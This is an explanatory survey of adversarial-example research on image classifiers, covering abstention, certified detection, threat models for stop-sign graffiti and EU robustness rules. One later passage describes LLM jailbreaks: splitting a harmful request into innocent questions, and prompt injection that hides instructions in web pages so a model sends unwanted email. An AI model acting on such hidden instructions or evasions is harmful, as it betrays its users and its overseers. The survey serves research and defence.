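Before opening the contest, the organisers set a warm-up with fixed attacks. One made small pixel changes within a norm ball, using a gradient estimated by trial and error. Another tried a grid of rotations and shifts. A third, the boundary attack, needed only the model's decisions. The table gives results from the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Each figure is the accuracy on the 80% of pictures the model was most confident about.

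| Model | Date | Clean pictures | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | Norm-ball attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ImageNet network | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Letting a model abstain isn't enough by itself, because it can give wrong answers with high confidence. Under the norm-ball attack, the undefended network declined to answer on the fifth of the pictures where its confidence was lowest, and still got almost all the others wrong.

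Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the perfect entry on 14 December 2019. They combined adversarial training with a penalty that keeps the network's loss nearly linear around each training picture, which makes errors easier to find with a gradient search.

A perfect score on fixed attacks is still weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had written a defence in a few lines of code that adds random noise to the picture and rounds the model's outputs to 0 or 1. It stopped both pixel attacks completely, but only by masking gradients and constantly moving the border between the classes. Qin and Uesato's method was far more serious, but only the open contest could have shown whether it would withstand attackers who could adapt.

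That contest seems never to have run. In April 2020 the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch, according to a status note in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a software catalogue's copy of the project's page. The code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. One user asked, "Has this contest been abandoned?", according to Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*. There is no sign of a launch or an official cancellation.

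### Why a model needs to see the whole batch

Theorists have proved guarantees for inputs that an attacker chooses without any restriction. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that receives labelled training examples and then a batch of unlabelled test inputs, some or all of which may come from an attacker. They argue that the learner must be able to abstain and must see the whole batch before it answers.

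If every training example is the same picture, the learner cannot determine the right label for a very different one. Without the option to abstain, it could mislabel an entire batch of such pictures.

Deciding whether to abstain on each input separately isn't enough. Nearly every trained model is confidently wrong about some input, and an attacker who finds one can submit it 10,000 times. Each copy looks normal by itself, and only by examining the whole batch can a defender see thousands of nearly identical inputs in a region with little or no training data.

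Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. The correct label is "positive" inside some unknown interval and "negative" outside it. If the training examples at 4 and 6 are positive and those at 1 and 9 are negative, one end of the interval must lie between 1 and 4, and the other between 6 and 9. A model that abstains in those two gaps and answers everywhere else can't make a mistake.

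The problem is harder when there are no positive training examples, because the interval could be in any gap between neighbouring negative examples. A model that abstained in every gap would abstain on almost everything. If the model sees the whole batch of test inputs first, it can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, say, 100 of them, and answer "negative" elsewhere. The interval lies within a single gap, so the model makes at most 100 mistakes.

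This rule also causes few abstentions on ordinary inputs. With 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each. An average gap contains about 0.01% of ordinary inputs, so the model abstains on about 1% of ordinary inputs, or a few times that if the attacker fills the widest gaps. The error rate on the batch is at most 1%. Lowering the threshold below 100 test inputs per gap would reduce errors but increase abstentions.

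### Rejectron

The general version of this trade-off is called PQ learning. P is the source of the training examples, and Q is the source of the test inputs, which can be anything. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(share of P on which the model abstains) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε

The definition limits abstentions on P rather than Q because abstaining on most of Q may be right, for example if Q is all static.

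Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, works with a fixed class of possible rules, such as all intervals on a line, and assumes that the class contains the correct rule.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, h, on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain on every input where they disagree, and return to step 2 with the inputs that remain. Otherwise, stop.

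Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so the algorithm stops within 1/ε rounds. Few errors remain when it stops. The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on every training example, so if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the search in step 2 could have picked that rule, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron also never abstains on a training example. New inputs from P resemble the training examples, so it rarely abstains on them either, provided that the class is simple enough for the number of examples. With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate on the batch and the abstention rate on ordinary inputs are both at most

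√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can contain two points and leave out a third between them. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 7.6%.

Ignoring the logarithm, the limit shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), whereas it shrinks in proportion to d/n in ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Cutting the limit to a tenth therefore takes roughly 100 times as many examples instead of 10. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can do fundamentally better for every class.

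They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters, training the classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For the attack, they found one image of each letter that the classifier misread and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 steps out of 256. These copies made up half the batch, and the rest were ordinary letters. In a second test, capital letters replaced the copies.

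The simplified algorithm trains another model to tell training images from test images, then abstains on any that clearly look like test images. At a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and unnecessary abstentions low in both tests. SelectiveNet, a leading method that assesses each image separately, had an error rate of 0.81% in the test with capitals but 76.78% in the test with copies. However, the copying attack is almost ideal for a method that detects suspicious clusters, and an attacker who submitted many different misread letters would be harder to spot.

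### The limits of the guarantee

The formula gives no useful guarantee for today's image networks. A neural network's VC dimension, d, is usually at least roughly its number of adjustable weights. For a small network with d of one million, a 10% limit would require nearly 7 billion labelled pictures and a test batch just as large. Rejectron must also find whichever rule in the class makes the fewest errors, and nobody can do this reliably for neural networks.

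The assumption that some rule in the class is perfect also matters. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the test inputs and its abstention rate on ordinary inputs will both be below about 3.5%.

Rejectron needs a batch of inputs, which isn't always available. A service that scans uploaded images for illegal content can run it once a day, but a car has to read each sign immediately and can't wait to collect 10,000. The guarantee also limits only the rate of errors. At 7.6%, it allows up to 760 mistakes in a batch of 10,000, while a single mistake would lose the bird-or-bicycle contest, and an attacker may need to fool a car only once.

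Finally, the model may decline to answer on everything new. Its abstention rate on Q can exceed its rate on P by as much as the statistical distance between the two sources, which is 100% when they don't overlap. A sign reader trained on clean signs could meet the definition by abstaining on every sign with graffiti, which would prevent mistakes but leave those signs unread.

### Proving that confidence stays low

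A car needs a method that judges each image as it arrives. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) proved for individual images that no small change can make a network confident about them. Certificates normally guarantee instead that small changes won't alter a correct answer.

The proof limits how far any class's score can exceed any other's within a norm ball, using the same kind of range calculation as other verifiers. If a network has ten classes and no score can exceed another by more than 1, its confidence in any class is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. A completely uncertain network would give each class 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes. They proved that confidence stays at or below 22.7% for all changes of up to 0.01 per colour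 value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trained the network on CIFAR-10 pictures and 50 million other images, and adjusted it to lower the proven upper limit on its confidence around those other images. Some of the 50 million showed CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them made the network unsure about CIFAR-10 pictures too. In the version below, called GOOD, they therefore applied the limit only to the 80% of images for which it was easiest to achieve.

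The table compares four training methods. Every figure except accuracy is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 picture gets higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution image, so 50% is no better than guessing. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of other things, such as chimpanzees. The "guaranteed" columns assume that each out-of-distribution image gets the highest confidence its proven limit allows.

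| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, guaranteed | Noise, attacked | Noise, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% | 56.4% | 0% |
| Low confidence on other images | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% | 75.7% | 0% |
| Same, with adversarial training | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Same, with proven limits (GOOD) | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

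The results on noise are the most encouraging evidence so far that training can deal with it. Adversarial training works on noise when the goal is low confidence instead of a correct label, and formal verification confirms nearly all of the performance measured under attack. Uniform noise is also easy to sample at random, so a tester can estimate what share of it has a certificate, which nobody can do for graffiti.

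These certificates cover changes of only two or three steps out of 255 around each noise image. Salvatore and colleagues found that a search starting from static can reach a confident label, but this doesn't conflict with the certificates because that search had no limit on how far it could move from the starting image.

The guarantee for CIFAR-100 is worse than random guessing, but still better than the second network's result under attack. Results were much better for a network that reads house numbers, which look less like other photographs. With changes of up to 0.03, it was guaranteed at least 97% for every kind of out-of-distribution image in the main results. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% from ordinary training.

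Certifying low confidence reduces accuracy less than certifying correct answers. GOOD matched the 90.1% accuracy of ordinary training, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks certified to answer correctly under changes of up to 2/255, slightly smaller than those GOOD allows, got only about 84 to 85% of unaltered pictures right. A low-confidence certificate doesn't apply to real CIFAR-10 pictures, so the network doesn't have to ignore useful details in them. For the same reason, it gives no protection against a sticker on a stop sign.

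### Attackers can target the detector

The second row of the table illustrates a common objection to abstention. That network was the best of the four at recognising unaltered images from outside its classes, but small changes to those images reduced its score from 92.4% to 11.0%. It usually assigned higher confidence to the altered chimpanzee images than to real CIFAR-10 pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite earlier work on such attacks, including Sehwag and colleagues' 2019 analysis of adversarial examples made from out-of-distribution images.

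Detectors for altered inputs have a similar history. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the detection methods they examined. Supporters of abstention can reply that this is a reason to train and certify the detector, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, and the third and fourth rows show that doing so helps. But that doesn't settle whether getting a model to abstain is any easier than getting it to answer correctly.

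Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that letting a model decline to answer at most doubles the size of the change it can handle. Suppose a detector labels clean pictures correctly and, for any change up to a distance ε, either gives the right answer or abstains. It can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is right for any change up to ε/2.

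The classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture and uses its answer if it gives one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always finds one because the clean original is within range. Every image in range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong answer within that distance, so the label is correct.

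Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search would take far too long for a real neural network, so this classifier is impractical, but Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. More computing time alone isn't known to make classifiers much more robust, so a detector that implies a classifier more robust than any known probably has errors that its designers missed.

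He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Another detector allowed changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

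A factor of two is still useful. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector abstains whenever it finds a different label within ε/2 of its input. The best certified classifier he considered had 39% accuracy at 4/255, so the theorem implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. Researchers had already built a fast detector that reached 37% at 8/255. However, the theorem's detector also abstains on clean pictures that lie too close to another class.

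The proof needs a measure of distance in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Stickers, as usually described, don't meet this requirement, because two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one patch of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches, so abstention could help more with graffiti than with small pixel changes. His theorem also doesn't cover static, which has no clean original for the search to find.

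### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

For meaningless inputs, the theoretical objection is that a model learns only from familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) proved several theorems on when a model cannot learn to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, though they found that some of these conditions may not hold in practice.

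Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and there is no limit on the number of examples, because the unfamiliar inputs could still lie in the tiny spaces between the familiar examples.

They also proved a positive result for the case in which every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can then accept anything within τ of a training example and abstain on the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it abstains on fewer familiar inputs as the training examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs fit inside a region of limited size, it is also possible to know in advance how many examples will be enough.

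The number of examples needed can be enormous. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural images vary in roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. If familiar pictures filled a round region of 20 dimensions that was ten times τ across, the learner would need at least 5²⁰ examples, or about 100 trillion, to accept them all. Real detectors need far fewer because they compare a network's learned features instead of raw pixels, but an attacker can manipulate those features.

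Whether the gap exists depends on which noise the model has to handle. Pure static is very far from any photograph, which fits the strong guarantees that Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained for it. But a photograph of a cat can fade into static through a series of pictures that each differ only slightly from the last, with no gap along the way. The bird-or-bicycle rules avoid this problem by discarding every picture on which the judges disagree, so the model's answers on the pictures in between don't count.

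### What happens after the model abstains

Abstaining is useful only if something sensible can happen next. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that can ask the user when it can't determine who should receive a private message. An image filter can send doubtful pictures to a human moderator. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, a person could take over or the system could switch to a safe state.

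A moving car has fewer options. It sees a sign many times as it approaches, so it can ignore an unclear frame and wait for a better one, but a sticker stays on the sign in every frame. The car could also slow down whenever it can't read a sign. An attacker who wants to disrupt traffic would then only need to make the model abstain, which is easier than making it give a particular wrong answer. Both the contest and Tramèr's definition would count that abstention as a success for the defender.

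How often the model abstains on ordinary inputs matters just as much. A model that abstained on 20% of clean pictures could have entered the bird-or-bicycle contest, but a car that failed to read one clean sign in five would need another source of information, such as a map of known signs. Without one, the car could treat every unread sign as a possible stop sign. That might be acceptable on a quiet street, but on a motorway the sudden braking could cause the kind of accident that abstention is supposed to prevent.

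## The case for fixing the threat model first

Some researchers think engineers should write down the threat model before they choose between training, proof and abstention. They argue that "robust to noise" and "robust to graffiti" are not yet goals, because nobody can say what result would meet them. A model that reads a sign with three stickers but misreads one painted half black passes or fails depending on what the speaker meant by graffiti. The phrase also doesn't specify how often a car may brake for a sign it can't read, which depends on the road, the speed and the traffic behind it.

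### Five kinds of attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by the inputs they may submit and looked for a real product or service that each kind might target.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| A given picture, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate crops or re-films a boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it |
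| Anything that people would take for a genuine input | Someone banned from a building disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | A spammer's email must still show the advertisement |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Distance from an original matters only for the pirate, who has to keep a particular match watchable, because the spammer can make a new picture from scratch. In the table, a vandal who leaves a stop sign readable belongs in the second row, and someone who shows a camera pure static belongs in the last.

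In well over fifty recent papers on defences, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a norm ball. These rules fit none of the rows well. The top row comes closest, but moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change by the usual measures of distance, even though it is hard to notice. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly criticised research that studies vision models in isolation.

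The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss one doesn't need to be subtle. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over takes far less skill than designing stickers, and no classifier will detect a fallen sign from any angle. Even without an attacker, a car has to cope with signs that blow over in the wind and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

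This argument is stronger against invisible changes than against stickers. People notice a fallen sign and put it back up, but a sticker that looks like vandalism may stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can give an attacker time and deniability, but they don't think an attacker has to be subtle.

In the simplest attack in their paper, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. This is easier if a defence has lowered the model's accuracy on such pictures.

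Whether such a defence is worth having depends on how often attacks occur. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on unaltered pictures and raised it by about 45.8 points under attack, assuming that the undefended network gets almost every attacked picture wrong. The adversarially trained network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of the pictures. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 1.7%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for a different defence, with a threshold of 7.1%.

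They also tested attacks that ignore the norm ball on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its own ball. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

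### What the small norm ball is good for

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, takes a partly different view in it, defending research on small changes as basic research that may help security later. He and two colleagues had proposed the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to score. A picture keeps its label if the change is small enough, so a computer can check a model's answers on any number of altered pictures without new human labels. They hoped that a solution would also work on other problems.

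Goodfellow also disagrees about what to count. He thinks security usually depends less on the share of the input space filled with errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat one. Counting only errors on ordinary pictures assumes that no attacker ever comes, which he considers too optimistic, though he also considers it too pessimistic to assume that one always does.

Catherine Olsson, who helped organise the bird-or-bicycle contest, treats small-change examples as a proof of concept. Olsson (2019) argues in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* that they are so easy to find that no system is safe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes. This holds even if no criminal ever uses an invisible change.

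In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat robustness within the norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness overall, as do Mangal and colleagues. It is necessary if the goal is to withstand every change that preserves a picture's content, because those include invisible changes, but not for every narrower goal. A model that only has to withstand paint on a tenth of a sign could fail on faint changes to every pixel and still do its job. Levine and Feizi's patch defence might be acceptable for that purpose, even though it did somewhat worse than an undefended network on faint changes.

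### System, environment and property

Formal verification has a standard way to write such goals down. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to attacks on neural networks:

S ∥ E ⊨ φ

Formal verification aims to prove that a system S, working in an environment E, has a property φ. Here S is the model, E is the attacker, and φ describes correct behaviour. The claim "robust to graffiti" describes E only vaguely and leaves out φ, so nobody can check it.

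Dreossi and colleagues then define what it means to fail. Given an input x, the model fails if there is another input x* that meets three conditions:

1. x* belongs to a stated set of admissible inputs.
2. The distance between x and x* is within a stated limit, α.
3. The model's behaviour on x* differs from its behaviour on x by at least a stated amount, β.

For graffiti, x could be a photograph of a clean sign, and the admissible inputs could be photographs of the same sign with paint or stickers on it. The distance could be the share of the sign's face that they cover, with α set to 10%. An attack searches for an x* that meets all three conditions, and a verifier tries to prove that none exists, so both methods can use the same definition.

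The definition also makes gaps in a requirement easier to see. Condition 3, like a certificate, checks only that the answer is stable, so a requirement for a car would also have to include a correct answer for the clean sign.

The gap is bigger for static, because there is no original picture x. An engineer can drop condition 2, but then the set of admissible inputs alone has to specify which inputs are covered. Dreossi and colleagues include that set in their definition but give no advice on choosing it, and the definition works just as well for a set of no practical interest.

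### Inputs without a boundary

Rando and colleagues argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made the problem harder. A jailbreak is a text that gets such a model to produce something harmful despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge the output. That judge makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly without stopping the harmful outputs that the judge misses.

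The inputs to a language model also have no natural limit. In image classification, the right answer depends on the picture, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has achieved nothing, and researchers could reasonably concentrate on small changes. But a harmful output from a language model is unacceptable whatever the request was, so any text could be an attack. Even asking the model to repeat a harmful passage would count, though it reveals no new weakness.

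Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to prevent because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not work out which answer fits the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

Static resembles a jailbreak in that any confident label is wrong, whichever static the camera receives. But anyone can read a confidence score, whereas deciding whether an output is harmful takes judgment. Prompt injection is a closer match. An attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page. It is often easy to check whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have, but the attacker can write anything in the hidden text.

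Rando and colleagues want papers to say whether they address real-world security or scientific understanding. An attack on a loosely defined target can be worth reporting in a security paper if the potential harm is clear. For papers that aim at understanding, they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions. They admit an exact definition doesn't guarantee progress, since researchers have worked on the norm-ball problem for a decade without solving it.

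### A specification for graffiti on stop signs

The requirement below is one way to make "robust to graffiti" testable. It applies to the whole system, from camera to output, including the detector that finds the sign, because testing on hand-cropped pictures would hide the detector's errors. The numbers are examples, and a carmaker would have to justify each one.

1. **Signs.** The requirement applies to upright American stop signs, 75 cm across, with nothing in front of them. Other parts of the car must deal with fallen and missing signs.
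2. **Coverage.** Paint or stickers may cover up to 10% of the face, in at most three pieces placed anywhere, as long as people can still read the word. Ten per cent is about the area of a 22 cm square.
3. **Colours.** The attacker may use any colour of ordinary paint or ink, but no lights, mirrors or reflective film.
4. **Distance.** The system must have its answer by the time the car is 35 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 during half a second of processing.
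5. **Angle and light.** The camera may be up to 30 degrees to either side, in daylight or with headlights at night, in dry weather.
6. **Knowledge.** The attacker has a copy of the model and can test designs at home without limit, but can't change the sign as the car approaches.
7. **Answers.** "Stop" is acceptable. So is "unreadable", if the car then slows down enough to stop at the sign. Any other answer is a failure, including missing the sign. The system may call at most one clean sign in 1,000 unreadable, so that it can't pass by abstaining on everything.
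8. **Standard.** The carmaker must say whether it promises a proof, a failed search for errors or a low error rate.

Changing one line of the threat model, such as the car's speed, can change the whole problem. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, a sign 35 metres away is about 39 pixels wide. At 100 km/h, the same calculation puts the deadline at about 127 metres, where the sign is only 11 pixels wide. Eykholt and colleagues took their laboratory photographs from no more than 40 feet (12 metres) away, which is too late for a car at either speed.

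Line 8 matters most. A proof would have to cover every design and every arrangement of up to three pieces. The patch certificates for road signs cover only a single small square, so no known system could pass by proof.

A carmaker could instead promise that a search found no failure, but it would have to say who searched, for how long and with what help. A buyer would learn much more from reading that five specialists had the model's code for two months and tried 100 printed designs on real roads than from reading "tested against attacks". Even after a search like that, a better team might find a failure the next day.

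An error rate is the easiest standard to check. If a tester picks 3,000 vandalised signs at random and the system misreads none of them, its true error rate on such signs is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But this rate covers only ordinary vandalism, and line 6 is irrelevant to it because nobody designed those marks to fool the model. A carmaker worried about both vandals and attackers needs an error rate and a search for marks that fool the model.

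### Sensor noise, static and "all noise"

The same approach works for some kinds of noise.

| Line | Sensor noise on a stop sign | Uniform static | "All noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clean signs seen through one model of camera | Images with every colour value drawn at random from 0 to 255 | No formula |
| Size of the change | Measured for that camera at each light level | None, or a small norm ball around each image | No original picture to measure from |
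| How often each input occurs | Known from physics and measurement | Every image is equally likely | Depends on an unnamed source |
| Attacker | None | None, or one who stays inside the ball | Free to pick any image that people would call noise |
| Acceptable answers | "Stop" or "unreadable" | No class above 20% confidence | No class above 20% confidence |
| Standard | Error rate | Error rate, or proof for the small balls | None that anyone could check in full |

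Sensor noise is the easiest case because engineers understand where it comes from. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, its count varies by about √N from one picture to the next, and the electronics add a little more noise. In dim light, with an average of 100 electrons and electronic noise of 3 electrons, the total variation is √(100 + 9), or about 10 electrons, which is 10% of the signal. A tester can add this much noise to clean photographs and count the model's mistakes.

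Even for sensor noise, "correct under all possible noise" would be a bad requirement. Random noise could turn one picture into almost any other, although the probability is extremely small. To meet the requirement for a picture of a stop sign, a model would have to label nearly every possible image "stop". Setting a maximum error rate avoids this problem, as does proving correctness for a set that contains all but a tiny share of the noise.

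For uniform static, an engineer can specify every part of the threat model, and the certificates of Bitterwolf and colleagues already meet a similar requirement for many images. But success on uniform static does not establish success on noise in general. Neighbouring values in uniform static differ by 85 steps on average, far more than in most photographs, so a program could reject practically all uniform static just by declining to answer whenever the average difference exceeds 60.

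Nearly every possible image looks like uniform static, so this short program would also be right about nearly every possible image. It would not help with blurred static or the striped patterns that fooled AlexNet. "Correct on 99.99% of all noise images" is therefore easy to achieve and nearly worthless as a target unless someone specifies how the noise is generated.

The hardest part of covering "all noise" is describing which inputs it includes. An engineer could use a formula, such as "every image farther than a distance τ from all the training pictures". Garov and Chaudhuri's learner abstains on exactly those images, so it covers "all noise" under that definition. But the formula also includes real stop signs that look unlike the ones in the training set, so the learner would abstain on those too.

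### How engineers and lawmakers set limits

Car engineers already write lists like these, called operational design domains. Each describes the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The first United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, allowed it only up to 60 km/h, on roads that had a barrier between the two directions of traffic and were closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When conditions fall outside the domain, the system must hand control back to the driver or stop the car.

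Europe's aviation safety agency asks for the same kind of description for machine-learning components in aircraft. Such a description can be too narrow, as the American rules for flight in ice once were. They specified clouds by temperature, water content and average droplet size, up to 50 micrometres across. In October 1994, an ATR 72 airliner flew through freezing drizzle with larger drops and crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. Regulators added larger drops to the rules in 2014. Because the old description was exact, investigators could see what it had left out.

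An operational design domain normally describes conditions, which can include faded signs and rain. It doesn't normally describe opponents, so line 6 of the graffiti specification belongs in a security analysis.

European law makes a similar division. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) contrasts these two phrases and concludes that the law accepts some remaining risk. It also explains that robustness covers accidents and cybersecurity covers attacks. Stripes that happen to be on a fence and the same stripes put up by a saboteur would therefore come under different duties, although the camera receives the same picture.

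*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Article contains no metrics or thresholds. They want every requirement to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable under which changes, and they consider "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague to test. They compare two studies that used the same general type of network on medical images. One tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured robustness, but a hospital could learn little about one risk from the study of the other.

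As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, and lawmakers must take Article 15 into account when they update those rules.

For other high-risk systems, technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a company that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for these systems, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

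The standard for attacks is further along than the one for accidents. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft on cybersecurity that names adversarial examples, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. Robustness was first meant to share a standard with accuracy, and AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI agency, still refers to that plan. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, shows that work on a separate robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026. ISO/IEC also have a draft on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, which could help with error rates, but someone would still have to tell testers which inputs to sample and how many errors to allow.

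## Does robustness to one kind of input carry over to others?

A threat model for graffiti has to list what a vandal may do to a sign, and any such list will be incomplete. The omissions matter less if robustness to one kind of input carries over to others. If a model trained on signs with paint and stickers also correctly classifies signs with mud and ivy, engineers can cover a family of inputs by training on part of it. Otherwise, they have to anticipate each kind of noise or graffiti and build a separate defence against it.

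### Two kinds of noise that look alike

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested image networks on random noise in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess would be right 6.25% of the time. They then trained separate copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on different distortions. Two of these distortions look like grain to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white.

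Each network trained on a single distortion beat human observers by a large margin on that distortion, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa.

Training on more distortions hardly helped. A network trained on eight distortions, including one of the two noises, got only 11 to 14% right on the other noise, where guessing would get about 6%. A network trained on that noise directly got over 70%.

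People were more robust than three ordinary ImageNet networks on nearly every distortion, even though they can't have had practice with most of them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival. So robustness can carry over in a visual system, but it didn't in the networks trained on distorted images, which had learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet.

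### Random corruptions and larger training sets

The usual benchmark for random damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 75 computer-generated corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog at several strengths, to ImageNet photographs, without searching for the worst version of each corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness between AlexNet and the newer, much more accurate ResNets. The ResNets made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all photographs.

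More training data changed this. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, cite evidence that it "helps tremendously" on benchmarks of this type, based on networks trained on about a billion images. But a billion internet photographs include plenty of grain, blur and bad weather, so the larger training set may have covered more of the family directly. In that case, the gain didn't carry over from other kinds of input. The distinction hardly matters to a carmaker worried only about chance corruption.

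ImageNet-C may even understate how well models handle corrupted images in practice. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who object that the benchmark treats every corrupted picture as the model's first encounter with that corruption. A car that has been driving in fog for ten minutes could adapt to it.

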